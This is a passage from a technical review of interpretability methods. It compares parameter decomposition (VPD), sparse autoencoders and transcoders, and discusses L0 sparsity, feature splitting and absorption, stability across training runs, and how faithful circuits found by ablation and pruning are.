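| Transcoder as a decomposition | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

On the two larger models, VPD was no better than guessing, and it stayed close to chance when the researchers raised the importance threshold to 0.01 or 0.1. Adding a loss for the matrix's output raised VPD's scores only slightly, to 0.43, 0.25 and 0.24. The researchers also removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature of the matrix's output. For VPD, the effect was no more concentrated on that feature than when they removed random pieces. For the transcoder, it was 2.5 to 4.3 times as concentrated as with random pieces.

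These results more likely reflect a failure in VPD's training than a difficulty in interpreting rank-one pieces of large models, since ASPD's pieces are also rank-one and did well. In Gemma, when at least one of two VPD pieces was active on a token, both were active 44% of the time on average, compared with 10% for the transcoder and 3% for ASPD. Pieces that all switch on together aren't useful as separate units. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that VPD is sensitive to the weight on the importance loss and that a new model usually needs fresh tuning. They also designed it to decompose all the matrices together, and their own run used about 13 billion tokens. Cao and colleagues may have given their own method more attention than VPD, which they were testing as a rival. So far, though, the evidence that VPD's units are as interpretable as transcoder latents comes from small models.

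Giving VPD more subcomponents barely changes how many it uses, a property that L0 doesn't measure. However, VPD runs with different random seeds agree with each other less than runs of ordinary transcoders do.

### Which description should be short?

A single rank-one piece may be too small a unit. One mechanism can involve several matrices, and if its pieces are always important together, we might prefer to count them as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces by minimising a cost in bits:

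$$\text{cost} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \big( \log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i \big).$$

Here k is the number of groups, $r_i$ is the number of rank-one pieces in group i, and $s_i$ is now the number of tokens on which at least one of them has an importance above 0.01. The algorithm starts with every piece in its own group and merges pairs of groups until merging stops reducing the cost. It includes some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck.

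The two terms measure how much information we must send to two different receivers. The first has the whole dictionary of groups and wants to follow the model over a large dataset, so we only have to name the active groups, at $\log_2 k$ bits each. The second has no dictionary and wants an explanation of a single token, so we have to send the weights themselves, and the message gets longer as the number of pieces grows. The constant α sets how much the second receiver matters.

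If α is zero, the cheapest solution is to put everything in one group. Then k = 1, $\log_2 k = 0$ and the cost is zero, but the "component" is the whole network. Counting the actual weights leads to the opposite extreme. At seven bits per number, a piece of an MLP matrix takes 3,840 × 7 = 26,880 bits, and almost no merger is worthwhile. For two pieces that are important equally often, with a share q of one's tokens also belonging to the other, merging lowers the cost if

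$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q} \cdot \frac{\log_2 k}{2},$$

provided there are many groups. With 10,000 groups, the two pieces should merge at q above 13% if α is 1, above 50% if α is 6.6, and above 99.97% if α is 26,880.

The same decomposition could therefore have an L0 of about 205 or of 1, depending on α. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they seldom used the groups because most pieces were interpretable individually. The method also misses some natural groups because it only groups pieces that are important on the same token. For example, the query and key pieces of an attention mechanism may belong together but act at different positions.

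The choice of α is part of a larger question that Bushnaq and colleagues raise about what we want a short description of. SAEs shorten the description of a model's activations, while VPD shortens the description of the parameters that matter on a token. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, meaning the sequence of steps from input to output, which neither method provides. They call the length of the parameter description "merely a proxy measure" for it.

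If 16 subcomponents of an MLP's input matrix are active, each can write to all 3,072 neurons, and every neuron applies its nonlinear function to the sum. The active subcomponents of the output matrix then take their input from all 3,072 results. To explain how the 16 input subcomponents affect 16 output subcomponents, we may have to understand what happens at thousands of neurons. A transcoder with 16 active latents has only 16 nonlinear functions to explain, although they aren't the model's own. Counting weights doesn't capture this difference, because the neurons' nonlinear functions have no weights.

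A preliminary analysis by Bushnaq and colleagues suggests that subcomponents interact at the neurons more simply than they could in the worst case, but the researchers describe this as far from definitive. They know of no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Without such a measure, we can't check their condition for applying Occam's razor, which is that the objects being counted use a similar amount of machinery.

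## When the sparser dictionary has the wrong features

When two dictionaries reconstruct the same activations equally well, the sparser one can still describe the network less accurately. As we saw with features A and B, adding a latent for a combination of features lowers L0 without changing the reconstruction, even if the network processes those features separately.

### Splitting and absorption

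Feature splitting can halve L0 without any loss of accuracy. Suppose a model represents dogs with a direction d and adds a smaller, perpendicular direction for each of four breeds, so that a token about breed i has the activation d + ½rᵢ. A dictionary with one latent for d and one for each breed direction uses two latents on every dog token, while a dictionary with one latent for each sum d + ½rᵢ uses only one. If a later layer uses only d, for instance to predict "bark", the sparser dictionary represents that single cause as four separate latents.

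In absorption, the general latent stays in the dictionary but stops responding to some of its cases. Let p be the direction for words that start with "a", and c an extra direction for words that start with "ab". A dictionary with latents for p and c activates both on "about", while a dictionary with latents for p and p + c activates only p + c. Both have two latents and reconstruct the activations without error, so any pressure towards a lower L0 favours absorption. A researcher who has labelled the p latent "starts with a" will then find it inactive on "about".

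*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) reports this pattern in SAEs for a Google embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector. For each prefix, the table gives the share of inputs with that prefix on which a latent was active.

| Dictionary width | Latent | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | "a" | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | "a" | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
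| 2,048 | "ab" | 0% | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "ap" | 0% | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| 2,048 | "as" | 3% | 0% | 0% | 78% |

In the wider dictionary, specific latents have mostly replaced the general latent, except on "ah", which has no latent of its own. As the dictionaries grew further, the best latent for "a" eventually recovered. But the small SAEs had 32 active latents per text, while the largest had 128. When Peng and colleagues gave the small SAEs 128 too, the dip disappeared. They suspect that splitting is mainly caused by allowing too few active latents.

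Merging can also go the other way, with one general latent standing in for several specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this pays. They give a parent concept the direction v and each child the direction v + αrᵢ, where the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other. If k children are present, k child latents describe the activation exactly at a cost of λk, where λ is the price of an active latent. A single parent latent costs λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent latent is therefore cheaper when

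$$\lambda > \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

With three children and α = ½, the threshold is λ = 0.375. At λ = 0.3, the loss is 0.90 with the child latents and 1.05 with the parent latent. At λ = 0.5, it is 1.50 with the child latents and 1.25 with the parent latent. If only one child is present, using the parent latent never lowers the loss, because it doesn't reduce the number of active units.

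Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although it is the reverse of the "ab" case, and they warn that researchers use the word in several senses. In 12 of 16 settings, TopK SAEs trained on such data switched strategy about where the formula predicts. They also studied families of nouns, such as "fruit" and its kinds, in public SAEs for Pythia-160M. Among families held back for the test, those with a higher predicted threshold leaned less towards their shared direction, with correlations of −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11. The held-out result matters because they had preregistered a different measure, which turned out to depend mostly on family size.

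### Too few active latents

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with an L0 below that value learns the wrong features. Researchers who plot accuracy against L0 treat L0 as a free choice.

Their smallest test has five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is present 40% of the time, so the true L0 is 2. One of them, f₀, tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of f₀. When f₀ instead tended to be absent whenever the others were present, that component was negative. In a language model where French poetry and Harry Potter rarely appear together, this would add a small negative component of the Harry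 Potter feature to the French poetry latent.

A larger test used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. The SAE with an L0 of 18 mixed some features but got many right, while the mixing affected every latent when the L0 was 5. Yet the SAE with an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the true features and the same L0 (4.88).

A case with two features shows how wrong features can reconstruct better. Feature 1 occurs alone 40% of the time, both features occur 40% of the time, and otherwise neither does. Each has strength 1, and the SAE has two latents but can use only one at a time. With the true directions, it misses feature 2 whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.4. Now tilt the latent for feature 1 so that it points along 0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂. The error is 0.308 when feature 1 is alone and 0.077 when both are present, for an average of

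$$0.4 \times 0.308 + 0.4 \times 0.077 \approx 0.154.$$

We can reduce the error to zero by leaving that latent on f₁ and pointing the other one along f₁ + f₂. The result is absorption, as in the "ab" case.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove a general version. Suppose features i and j are both present, with strengths mᵢ and mⱼ, but the budget allows only the latent for i. Tilting this latent towards j by a small amount ε lowers the squared error by about 2εmᵢmⱼ. The tilt raises the error on other inputs, but only in proportion to ε². For a small enough tilt, the reduction exceeds the increase, so training moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

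The proof predicts a positive tilt whenever two features exceed the budget together, but the trained SAEs didn't mix uncorrelated features, and they mixed negatively correlated ones with a minus sign. This may be because the proof assumes an SAE without constant terms. A trained SAE can use its constant term to supply the average amount of a missing feature, which would leave only the correlated part for the latents to represent. The constant could also explain part of the gap between 2.73 and 4.88, since the SAE with the true features had none.

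Still, this is a serious problem for comparisons along a frontier. At every L0 below 11, the true dictionary ranks below a wrong one on the plot. Comparing the two at equal accuracy doesn't help, because the wrong dictionary reaches any given accuracy with fewer active latents.

### Looking for a suitable L0

If many latents contain a bit of the same feature, they point in slightly similar directions. Two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with a shared feature have one of 0.09 with each other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore propose to train SAEs at many values of L0 and compute the average similarity between all pairs of the h decoder directions:

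$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{h(h-1)} \sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

In the test with 50 features, this was lowest at the true L0 of 11. But the suitable L0 depends on dictionary width. An SAE with only 25 latents did best at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present at once. Approaching the suitable L0 from above is also safer. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 learned the correct features, while one that started at 2 and moved up kept many wrong ones.

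The researchers then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both models, decoder similarity fell steeply as L0 rose, then levelled off at an L0 of around 200. The SAEs' performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked near this L0. Most of the open-source SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, which they consider too low.

Two separate measures suggest an L0 near 200, but nobody knows the true L0 of these models. In layer 5 of Gemma, decoder similarity stayed almost flat at values well above 200, so it is better at ruling out low values than at identifying the best one. At an L0 of 750 in layer 12, some latents appeared to have become cleaner and others more mixed, so there may be no single L0 that suits them all. But if a value near 200 is right, many published comparisons were made at an L0 of about 50, where the dictionary with the lower error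 can be the worse one.

### Does a wider dictionary split features?

Bushnaq and colleagues tested for splitting by running VPD with half, one, two and four times as many subcomponents as in their main decomposition. The number in use, meaning active at least once per million tokens, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. In transcoders with dictionary sizes of about 4,000 and 32,000, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

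VPD discourages splitting because it requires that unimportant pieces can take any strength without changing the output. Suppose VPD replaced one piece with ten near-copies at full strength, each important on a different tenth of the tokens. On any token, one copy would be important, and random masks would leave the other nine at half strength on average. The combined output would be about 5.5 times the correct size. Splitting doesn't cause this error in a transcoder, because its inactive latents are always exactly zero.

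Bushnaq and colleagues also compared output directions, counting two units as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In the per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the small one's latents had more than one match in the large one. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest run had more than one match in the largest.

This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because two VPD runs that differ only in their random seed have an average best match of about 0.48 between output directions. Many subcomponents therefore have no match above 0.5, let alone several. The steady number of subcomponents in use is better evidence that VPD avoids splitting, though it doesn't show that those 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents are the right ones.

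Several matches in a larger dictionary can also be a good sign. Choi and colleagues describe a latent for golden retrievers in an image model that had six counterparts in a dictionary four times as wide, including ones for fur, tails and muzzle shapes. The six responded to different parts of an image, and the sets of images they responded to overlapped only partly, so the larger dictionary seems to have added detail. To distinguish this from splitting, we have to check what the narrower latents respond to and whether the larger dictionary still has a latent for the general feature.

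Peng and colleagues found that general features often remain in larger SAEs. In two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match with similarity above 0.7 in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. Some of the extra latents in larger SAEs separated meanings that a smaller one had mixed. For example, one latent in a small SAE responded to mathematical transforms, the Transformers films and electrical transformers, which had separate latents in the largest SAE. An increase in the number of latents in use therefore doesn't by itself prove that features have split.

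### Same sparsity and error, different explanation

Even a fixed dictionary can offer two equally good explanations of one activation. Suppose that its directions include f₁, f₂ and f₃ = f₂ − f₁. Then

$$f_1 + f_2 = 2f_1 + f_3.$$

Both sides use two latents and have no error, but a reader sees the labels of f₁ and f₂ in one explanation and those of f₁ and f₃ in the other. L0 is the same for both, but description length sometimes differs, for instance if a strength of 2 is unusual for f₁ and so takes more bits to encode. An online post gives an approximate example from an SAE for Gemma 2, where the automatic labels in one explanation were about symbols and those in the other were about expressing inability. In that example, however, f₃ was almost identical to f₂, so the problem may lie more in the labels than in the choice of latents.

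The dictionary itself can vary too. Peng and colleagues consider a child feature c that occurs only when its parent p does. If their strengths are 1 and 2, we can write

$$2p + c = 2.5p + (c - \tfrac12 p).$$

The latents of a dictionary with directions p and c are active on exactly the same tokens as those of a dictionary with p and c − ½p. The two dictionaries have the same L0 and error, and labels based on the activating text would also agree. But a researcher who strengthens the child latent (c or c − ½p) to see what it does would push the model in a different direction with each dictionary.

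This ambiguity disappears under strict conditions. Peng and colleagues assume that activations are exact sparse combinations of features, and that every combination of the permitted size occurs with sufficiently varied strengths. They prove that no other well-behaved dictionary can then describe the activations exactly with fewer active units. A dictionary with fewer latents would need at least twice as many active at once. Real SAEs reconstruct activations with some error, and parent and child features don't occur in every combination, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a trained SAE has found the one right dictionary.

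Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee that the same latents will activate. For some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that is just as accurate and sparse but activates different latents on some inputs. They also trained TopK SAEs with 40 active latents on Pythia-160M from different random seeds. After they matched latents across SAEs, the directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.813, but the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was only 0.398, or about 23 shared latents out of 40. Two researchers using SAEs from different seeds would therefore have similar dictionaries but often list different features for the same token.

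### Agreement between training runs

Researchers usually measure agreement by finding each unit's most similar counterpart in another run. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity of these best matches, the share of them above 0.7, and a stricter count that requires encoder and decoder directions to agree. Bushnaq and colleagues use the average:

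| Units | Average best match across seeds |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, standard training | 0.61 |
| VPD, input directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, output directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |
| VPD directions before training | 0.13 |

VPD is far less consistent than standard transcoders, but slightly more consistent than transcoders that, like VPD, are trained on the model's output. The training objective therefore seems to explain much of the difference. A transcoder has more freedom in the intermediate layers when it only has to reproduce the final prediction than when it has to reproduce every MLP output.

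An average can hide a mixture of reliable and unreliable units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, varying only the initial values. They call a latent stable if it has a match above 0.7 in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it has such a match in at most 5%. The table shows some of their results for different SAE designs, all with 16,384 latents.

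| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

At an explained variance of 0.902, TopK is sparser than JumpReLU but has three times as many unstable latents. More training reduced instability, but about 8% of the latents in the main TopK setting were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. Unstable latents matter less than stable ones. They are active less than half as often, and removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones did much less damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions.

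### A failed method or many valid answers

Nelson and colleagues take disagreement as a sign of failure. They argue that if a network has one true mechanism and two SAEs propose different ones, at most one SAE can be correct. Choi and colleagues provide some support for this view with synthetic data, in which methods that agreed more across seeds also recovered the true features better, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. Their results also show that some of the instability is avoidable. Their own method, ConSDL, optimises the coefficients separately for each input throughout training. Across 36 settings on real image and language models, its dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.84 between seeds, 17.6% higher than the average of six SAE designs.

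Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a single correct decomposition exists. Neural networks learn well partly because many different settings of their weights work, and similarly, many different sets of subcomponents may describe a network equally faithfully. If so, Bushnaq and colleagues would rather judge a method by its faithfulness than by how well its results agree across seeds.

The results of Gerasimov and colleagues partly fit each view. Unstable latents from different runs lie in much the same subspace, but their individual directions differ. The researchers reproduced this with 100 synthetic features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs located the plane but mostly missed the correct directions of the 20 features within it. A reproducible subspace can therefore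 mean that many sets of axes are equally valid, or that one set is right and the method can't find it.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that a dictionary is right either. Among the TopK SAEs in the table, those with a lower L0 were more stable, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a low L0 makes SAEs mix features. If a mixture gives the lowest error, every run can learn the same mixture.

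Similar directions may also have different effects on the model. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass a test on the model's output, as well as how many have similar directions. Such a test would be especially useful for VPD, whose scores of about 0.5 don't show whether subcomponents from different runs have the same function.

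## Checking that a small circuit is the one the model uses

To find a circuit, researchers look for a small set of units that reproduces a behaviour while everything else is ablated. But a model has so many small sets of units that one of them may reproduce the behaviour in a way the full model never does. Choosing the smallest circuit at a given accuracy increases the risk of picking such a set.

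### Units that cancel each other

Suppose that on one prompt, units A, B and C add 2, 5 and −5 to the logit difference between the right and wrong answers.

| Units kept | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| A | 2 |
| A and B | 7 |
| A and C | −3 |

Removing B and C together leaves the output unchanged, so a search for the smallest circuit returns A alone. But removing only B or only C changes the output by 5, which is more than A contributes. On a prompt where C is inactive, the model's logit difference is 7, while the circuit's is still 2.

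Faithfulness and completeness don't detect this problem. If ablating all three units gives 0, the circuit has a perfect faithfulness of 1. It also has a perfect completeness of 0, because B and C add up to 0 without A.

Removing one unit at a time would expose the cancellation, but it can miss units that can replace each other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-2 has backup attention heads that take over when the heads that normally do a task are removed. For example, if the output is the larger of two contributions, and both are 5, removing either one leaves the output at 5, but removing both lowers it to 0.

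A search over sets of units can find one that does the task by coincidence. In a model with 10,000 units, there are about 2²⁹¹ ways to choose 30 of them. A task that assigns one of two answers to each of ten names has only 2¹⁰ possible answer keys. Most sets of 30 units do nothing useful, but the search only has to find one that works. Researchers have found parts of untrained networks with random weights that do well on image tasks.

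In an online discussion, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suspected that cancellation might also affect recent neuron circuits, but had not checked. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their individual attribution scores instead of searching over sets, which makes coincidental cancellation less likely, but their evaluation might not detect it if it occurred.

### Weight-sparse transformers

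One way to get smaller circuits is to train a model with fewer connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers that complete Python code, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

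The researchers then looked for circuits in 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. A node is one neuron, one attention channel, or one coordinate that a layer takes from the residual stream or adds to it. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they learned a mask that keeps or removes each node by minimising

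$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}.$$

The researchers looked for the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15, and repeated the search with other target losses. Switching a node on or off gives no useful gradient, so they used the gradient of a smooth function instead. They held each removed node at its average value over the pretraining data.

At equal task loss, circuits in the sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in dense models with a similar pretraining loss. Counting edges somewhat favours the sparse models, because a dense matrix connecting ten nodes to ten others adds 100 edges, while a sparse matrix may have only a few nonzero weights between the same nodes.

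Some of the circuits are small enough to describe completely. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes single quotes from double quotes. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second's to the end of the string.

Gao and colleagues also ablated the nodes in their circuits and left the rest of the network intact, which severely damaged performance. This shows that the circuits contain something necessary for the tasks, but a circuit that omits cancelling units can pass the same test. A circuit for counting nested brackets provides better evidence. It averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and lead to the wrong closing bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake. The prediction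 was about that model's behavior on unusual inputs, so it would probably have been wrong if the circuit merely fitted the task.

### A replication and critique

In February 2026, a researcher posted a replication that used models trained on short stories and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. On two of three tasks, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked interpretable, but further tests raised doubts about whether they described the original models.

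One task was to continue a phrase about a named person with "he" or "she". The critic changed the correct answers to a nonsensical rule, "is" for male names and "when" for female names. The pruning method still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed only about ten nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring. The nonsense circuit probably reuses nodes that distinguish male from female names. But training would not have taught the model to follow those names with "is" and "when", so the pruning method must have created a behaviour the model didn't have.

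Pruning also changed the roles of some nodes. One was active on female names in the pruned model but on male names in the original. Another indicated the gender of the first person in a sentence in the pruned model, but in the original its value at the final token didn't depend on that person's name. This can happen because ablating earlier nodes changes the inputs to the remaining ones. In one circuit, an attention head attended equally to every token, although in the original model it attended strongly to the name. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes responded almost only to names, so the circuit left out how the original model finds the name.

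The critic then tested whether circuits work on new cases. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person in a sentence about two people. The pruning prompts always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The original model was right on 89% of prompts with one man and one woman and on 81% of prompts with two people of the same gender. The critic ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached a low enough loss. Many of the resulting circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender. These circuits fitted the pruning prompts, but the original model must have been using a better rule.

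Layer normalisation can also make a circuit look better than it is. Before the model computes its predictions, it divides the stream vector by a measure of the vector's size. Suppose this size is 20 in the full model and the vector's component towards the right answer is 10, so the normalised component is 10/20 = 0.5. A pruned model with a component of 1 and a size of 2 also gets 0.5, although it has lost 90% of the signal. If we freeze the divisor at 20, it gets only 0.05. When the critic froze all the divisors at their original values, the circuits became much larger at the same loss. Freezing isn't a complete solution, because it helped the larger model's circuits on the same-gender prompts but made the smaller model's circuits worse.

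The critique is limited because its main tests used zero ablation, while OpenAI's researchers used mean ablation. The critic switched because zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. With mean ablation, however, the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that mean ablation is an imperfect test, but they think it is unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, because unusual activations should harm performance much more often than they help. This argument is good when the circuit is chosen in advance, but a search over circuits can pick out the rare cases where unusual activations help.

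The critic concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not that weight-sparse training is a bad idea. Finding out whether such training is promising would require repeating the comparison of sparse and dense models with a more faithful pruning method.

### What replaces a removed unit

Later layers take a removed unit's value as input, so an ablation has to supply another value in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two ways the replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information the model needs, while spoofing adds false information, for instance by making one prompt look like another. We want to measure deletion, but every ablation method may also cause some spoofing.

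Their own method, optimal ablation, replaces a unit with the constant that does the least damage. They compared methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people with the name of the one who receives something. For each method, they searched for circuits of various sizes. The last column gives the KL divergence of each method's circuits with 1,000 edges, relative to that of optimal ablation's.

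| Ablation | Value given to a removed unit | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | 1 |
| Counterfactual | Its value on a matched prompt with other names | 1.5 |
| Mean | Its average over the task's prompts | 2.6 |
| Resample | Its value on another prompt from the task | 8.3 |

If we fix the permitted error instead of the number of edges, optimal ablation gives the smallest circuits. Its constants carry no information about the prompt, so they can't reveal the answer. But training them gives the search extra freedom, and they might still make later layers work differently than they do in the full model.

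Zero ablation of single parts of GPT-2 small typically did about nine times as much damage as optimal ablation, compared with three times for mean ablation. This seems to conflict with the critic's smaller circuits under zero ablation. One possible reason is that most activations in a weight-sparse model are already zero, so setting activations to zero is less disruptive there than in GPT-2. Zeroing nodes may also shrink the stream vector more, so that normalisation amplifies what is left.

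The ablation method also affects what a circuit has to do. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give an example from a toy transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries each token's position to an attention head. Resampling leaves this information intact because positions are the same in every input, so the circuit doesn't need the connection. It does need the connection under zero ablation, which deletes the information. Similarly, under zero ablation an IOI circuit needs the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, but it doesn't under mean ablation over similar sentences.

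Miller and colleagues also tested a well-known IOI circuit that had originally reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. When they ablated the rest of the model, the circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the replacement value, whether they ablated nodes or edges, and whether they did so at every token position. Even with a fixed method, the scores varied widely between prompts. Because an average can hide failures, the 2024 paper *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* recommends examining the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model.

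The result of mean ablation depends on which text is used to compute the average. Arora and colleagues average over the task's own prompts. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI average over the pretraining data, so their circuits must also include the parts that carry what the prompts have in common. A circuit tested with counterfactual ablation can leave out even more. In one of the OpenAI tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so replacing a value with its counterpart from the other prompt doesn't remove that name. The test therefore doesn't measure the part of the circuit that copies the name.

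Causal scrubbing includes a stricter version of resampling, in which every removed unit can take any value it has on ordinary text. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, and they concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard.

### Removing unused units in any combination

These ablation methods differ in the values they use, but researchers normally apply them to all the unused units at once. VPD is stricter because the output has to stay correct under any combination of removals. In the example with units A, B and C, four sets include A, but only two of them give the correct logit difference of 2. B and C therefore also count as important, and the circuit grows from one unit to three.

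Partial removal exposes the same problem. If we give B and C random strengths between 0 and 1, the logit difference is

$$2 + 5\,(r_B - r_C),$$

which is negative 18% of the time. An adversary would choose r_B = 0 and r_C = 1, which gives −3. Random ablation measures how a circuit does on typical combinations, while adversarial ablation looks for the worst one. Both can make a circuit larger than joint removal does, because they reject circuits that depend on exact cancellation.

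Twenty unused units can be combined in about a million ways, so testing every combination is rarely practical. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) describes a way to train a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. Exhaustive testing was possible for 19 of the resulting circuits, with 5,952 subsets of edges in total. A typical edge interacted with about seven others, so testing edges one at a time would have missed much of what they do. These tests check how the parts of a circuit work together, but not whether the rest of the model is unnecessary.

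Bushnaq and colleagues give another reason for the stricter requirement. Suppose we invent a separate component for every input, choose its weights to produce the right output on that input, and call all the others unimportant. Each input then needs only one component, and removing the rest leaves the output correct. But this is a lookup table, which we could build without examining the model's internals. If we keep the components for two inputs, their weights add up and generally make both outputs wrong. Under the stricter requirement, the components that explain one input must still produce the right output on it when we add those that explain another. This lets us combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the model's wider behaviour.

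Chen and colleagues found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that each solved the task perfectly under zero ablation but shared only 96 edges. They conclude that a model can have several valid mechanisms for one task. They also report that removing the first circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to 46%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two names, even though the rest of the model still contained 93% of the second circuit. Perhaps the 96 shared edges are crucial, or perhaps the second circuit works only when most of the model is missing. In the second case, it would be a poor description of how the full model solves the task. Testing the second circuit with random sets of other edges restored would help decide between these explanations.

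### How much robustness to require

VPD's own decomposition only partly meets the stricter requirement. When Bushnaq and colleagues tested it against an adversary, the KL divergence rose sharply as they gave the adversary more steps.

| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Giving every token in the vocabulary the same probability would produce a KL divergence of about 8. After 160 steps, the altered model does much worse than this because it assigns high probability to the wrong tokens. Requiring robustness against a stronger adversary would probably raise VPD's average of 205 active pieces per token.

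However, Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness is too strict a requirement. In a model with superposition, inactive circuits can still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 inactive pieces each change a logit by 0.001, half of them upwards and half downwards. Their effects cancel, and random removals usually change the logit by less than 0.1. But an adversary can change it by 5 by keeping all 5,000 pieces that push the logit up and removing the rest. A fully robust description would have to include these pieces, even though the model hardly uses them. This would make the description far longer but hardly more useful for predicting what the model does.

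To limit this kind of exploitation, the researchers make the adversary use the same strengths for every passage in a batch. Noise that helps the adversary on one passage should then help less on others, while a systematic flaw in the decomposition would still affect many of them. The figures in the table include this restriction, with 128 passages per batch. Noise tailored to a single passage therefore can't explain the whole effect, although the adversary had thousands of pieces to adjust and could still have exploited peculiarities of the batch.

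Bushnaq and colleagues have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough, but they suggest basing it on the ablations people actually want to make. For instance, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the pieces that matter only in biology texts, and would need the model to work as before on everything else. That edit is unlikely to match the exact combination an adversary finds after hundreds of steps. They still consider the current decomposition less robust than they would like, and expect that it can be improved substantially.

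## Tests against random baselines and known features

A dictionary of random directions can also give sparse descriptions of a network's activations. If a trained dictionary is sparse because it has learned the network's features, it should do clearly better than a random one at the same L0. The training method should also find the right features in artificial data, where they are known.

### Frozen baselines

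Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs in which one part stays at or near its random starting values:

- Frozen decoder: the output directions stay random, and training adjusts only the encoder.
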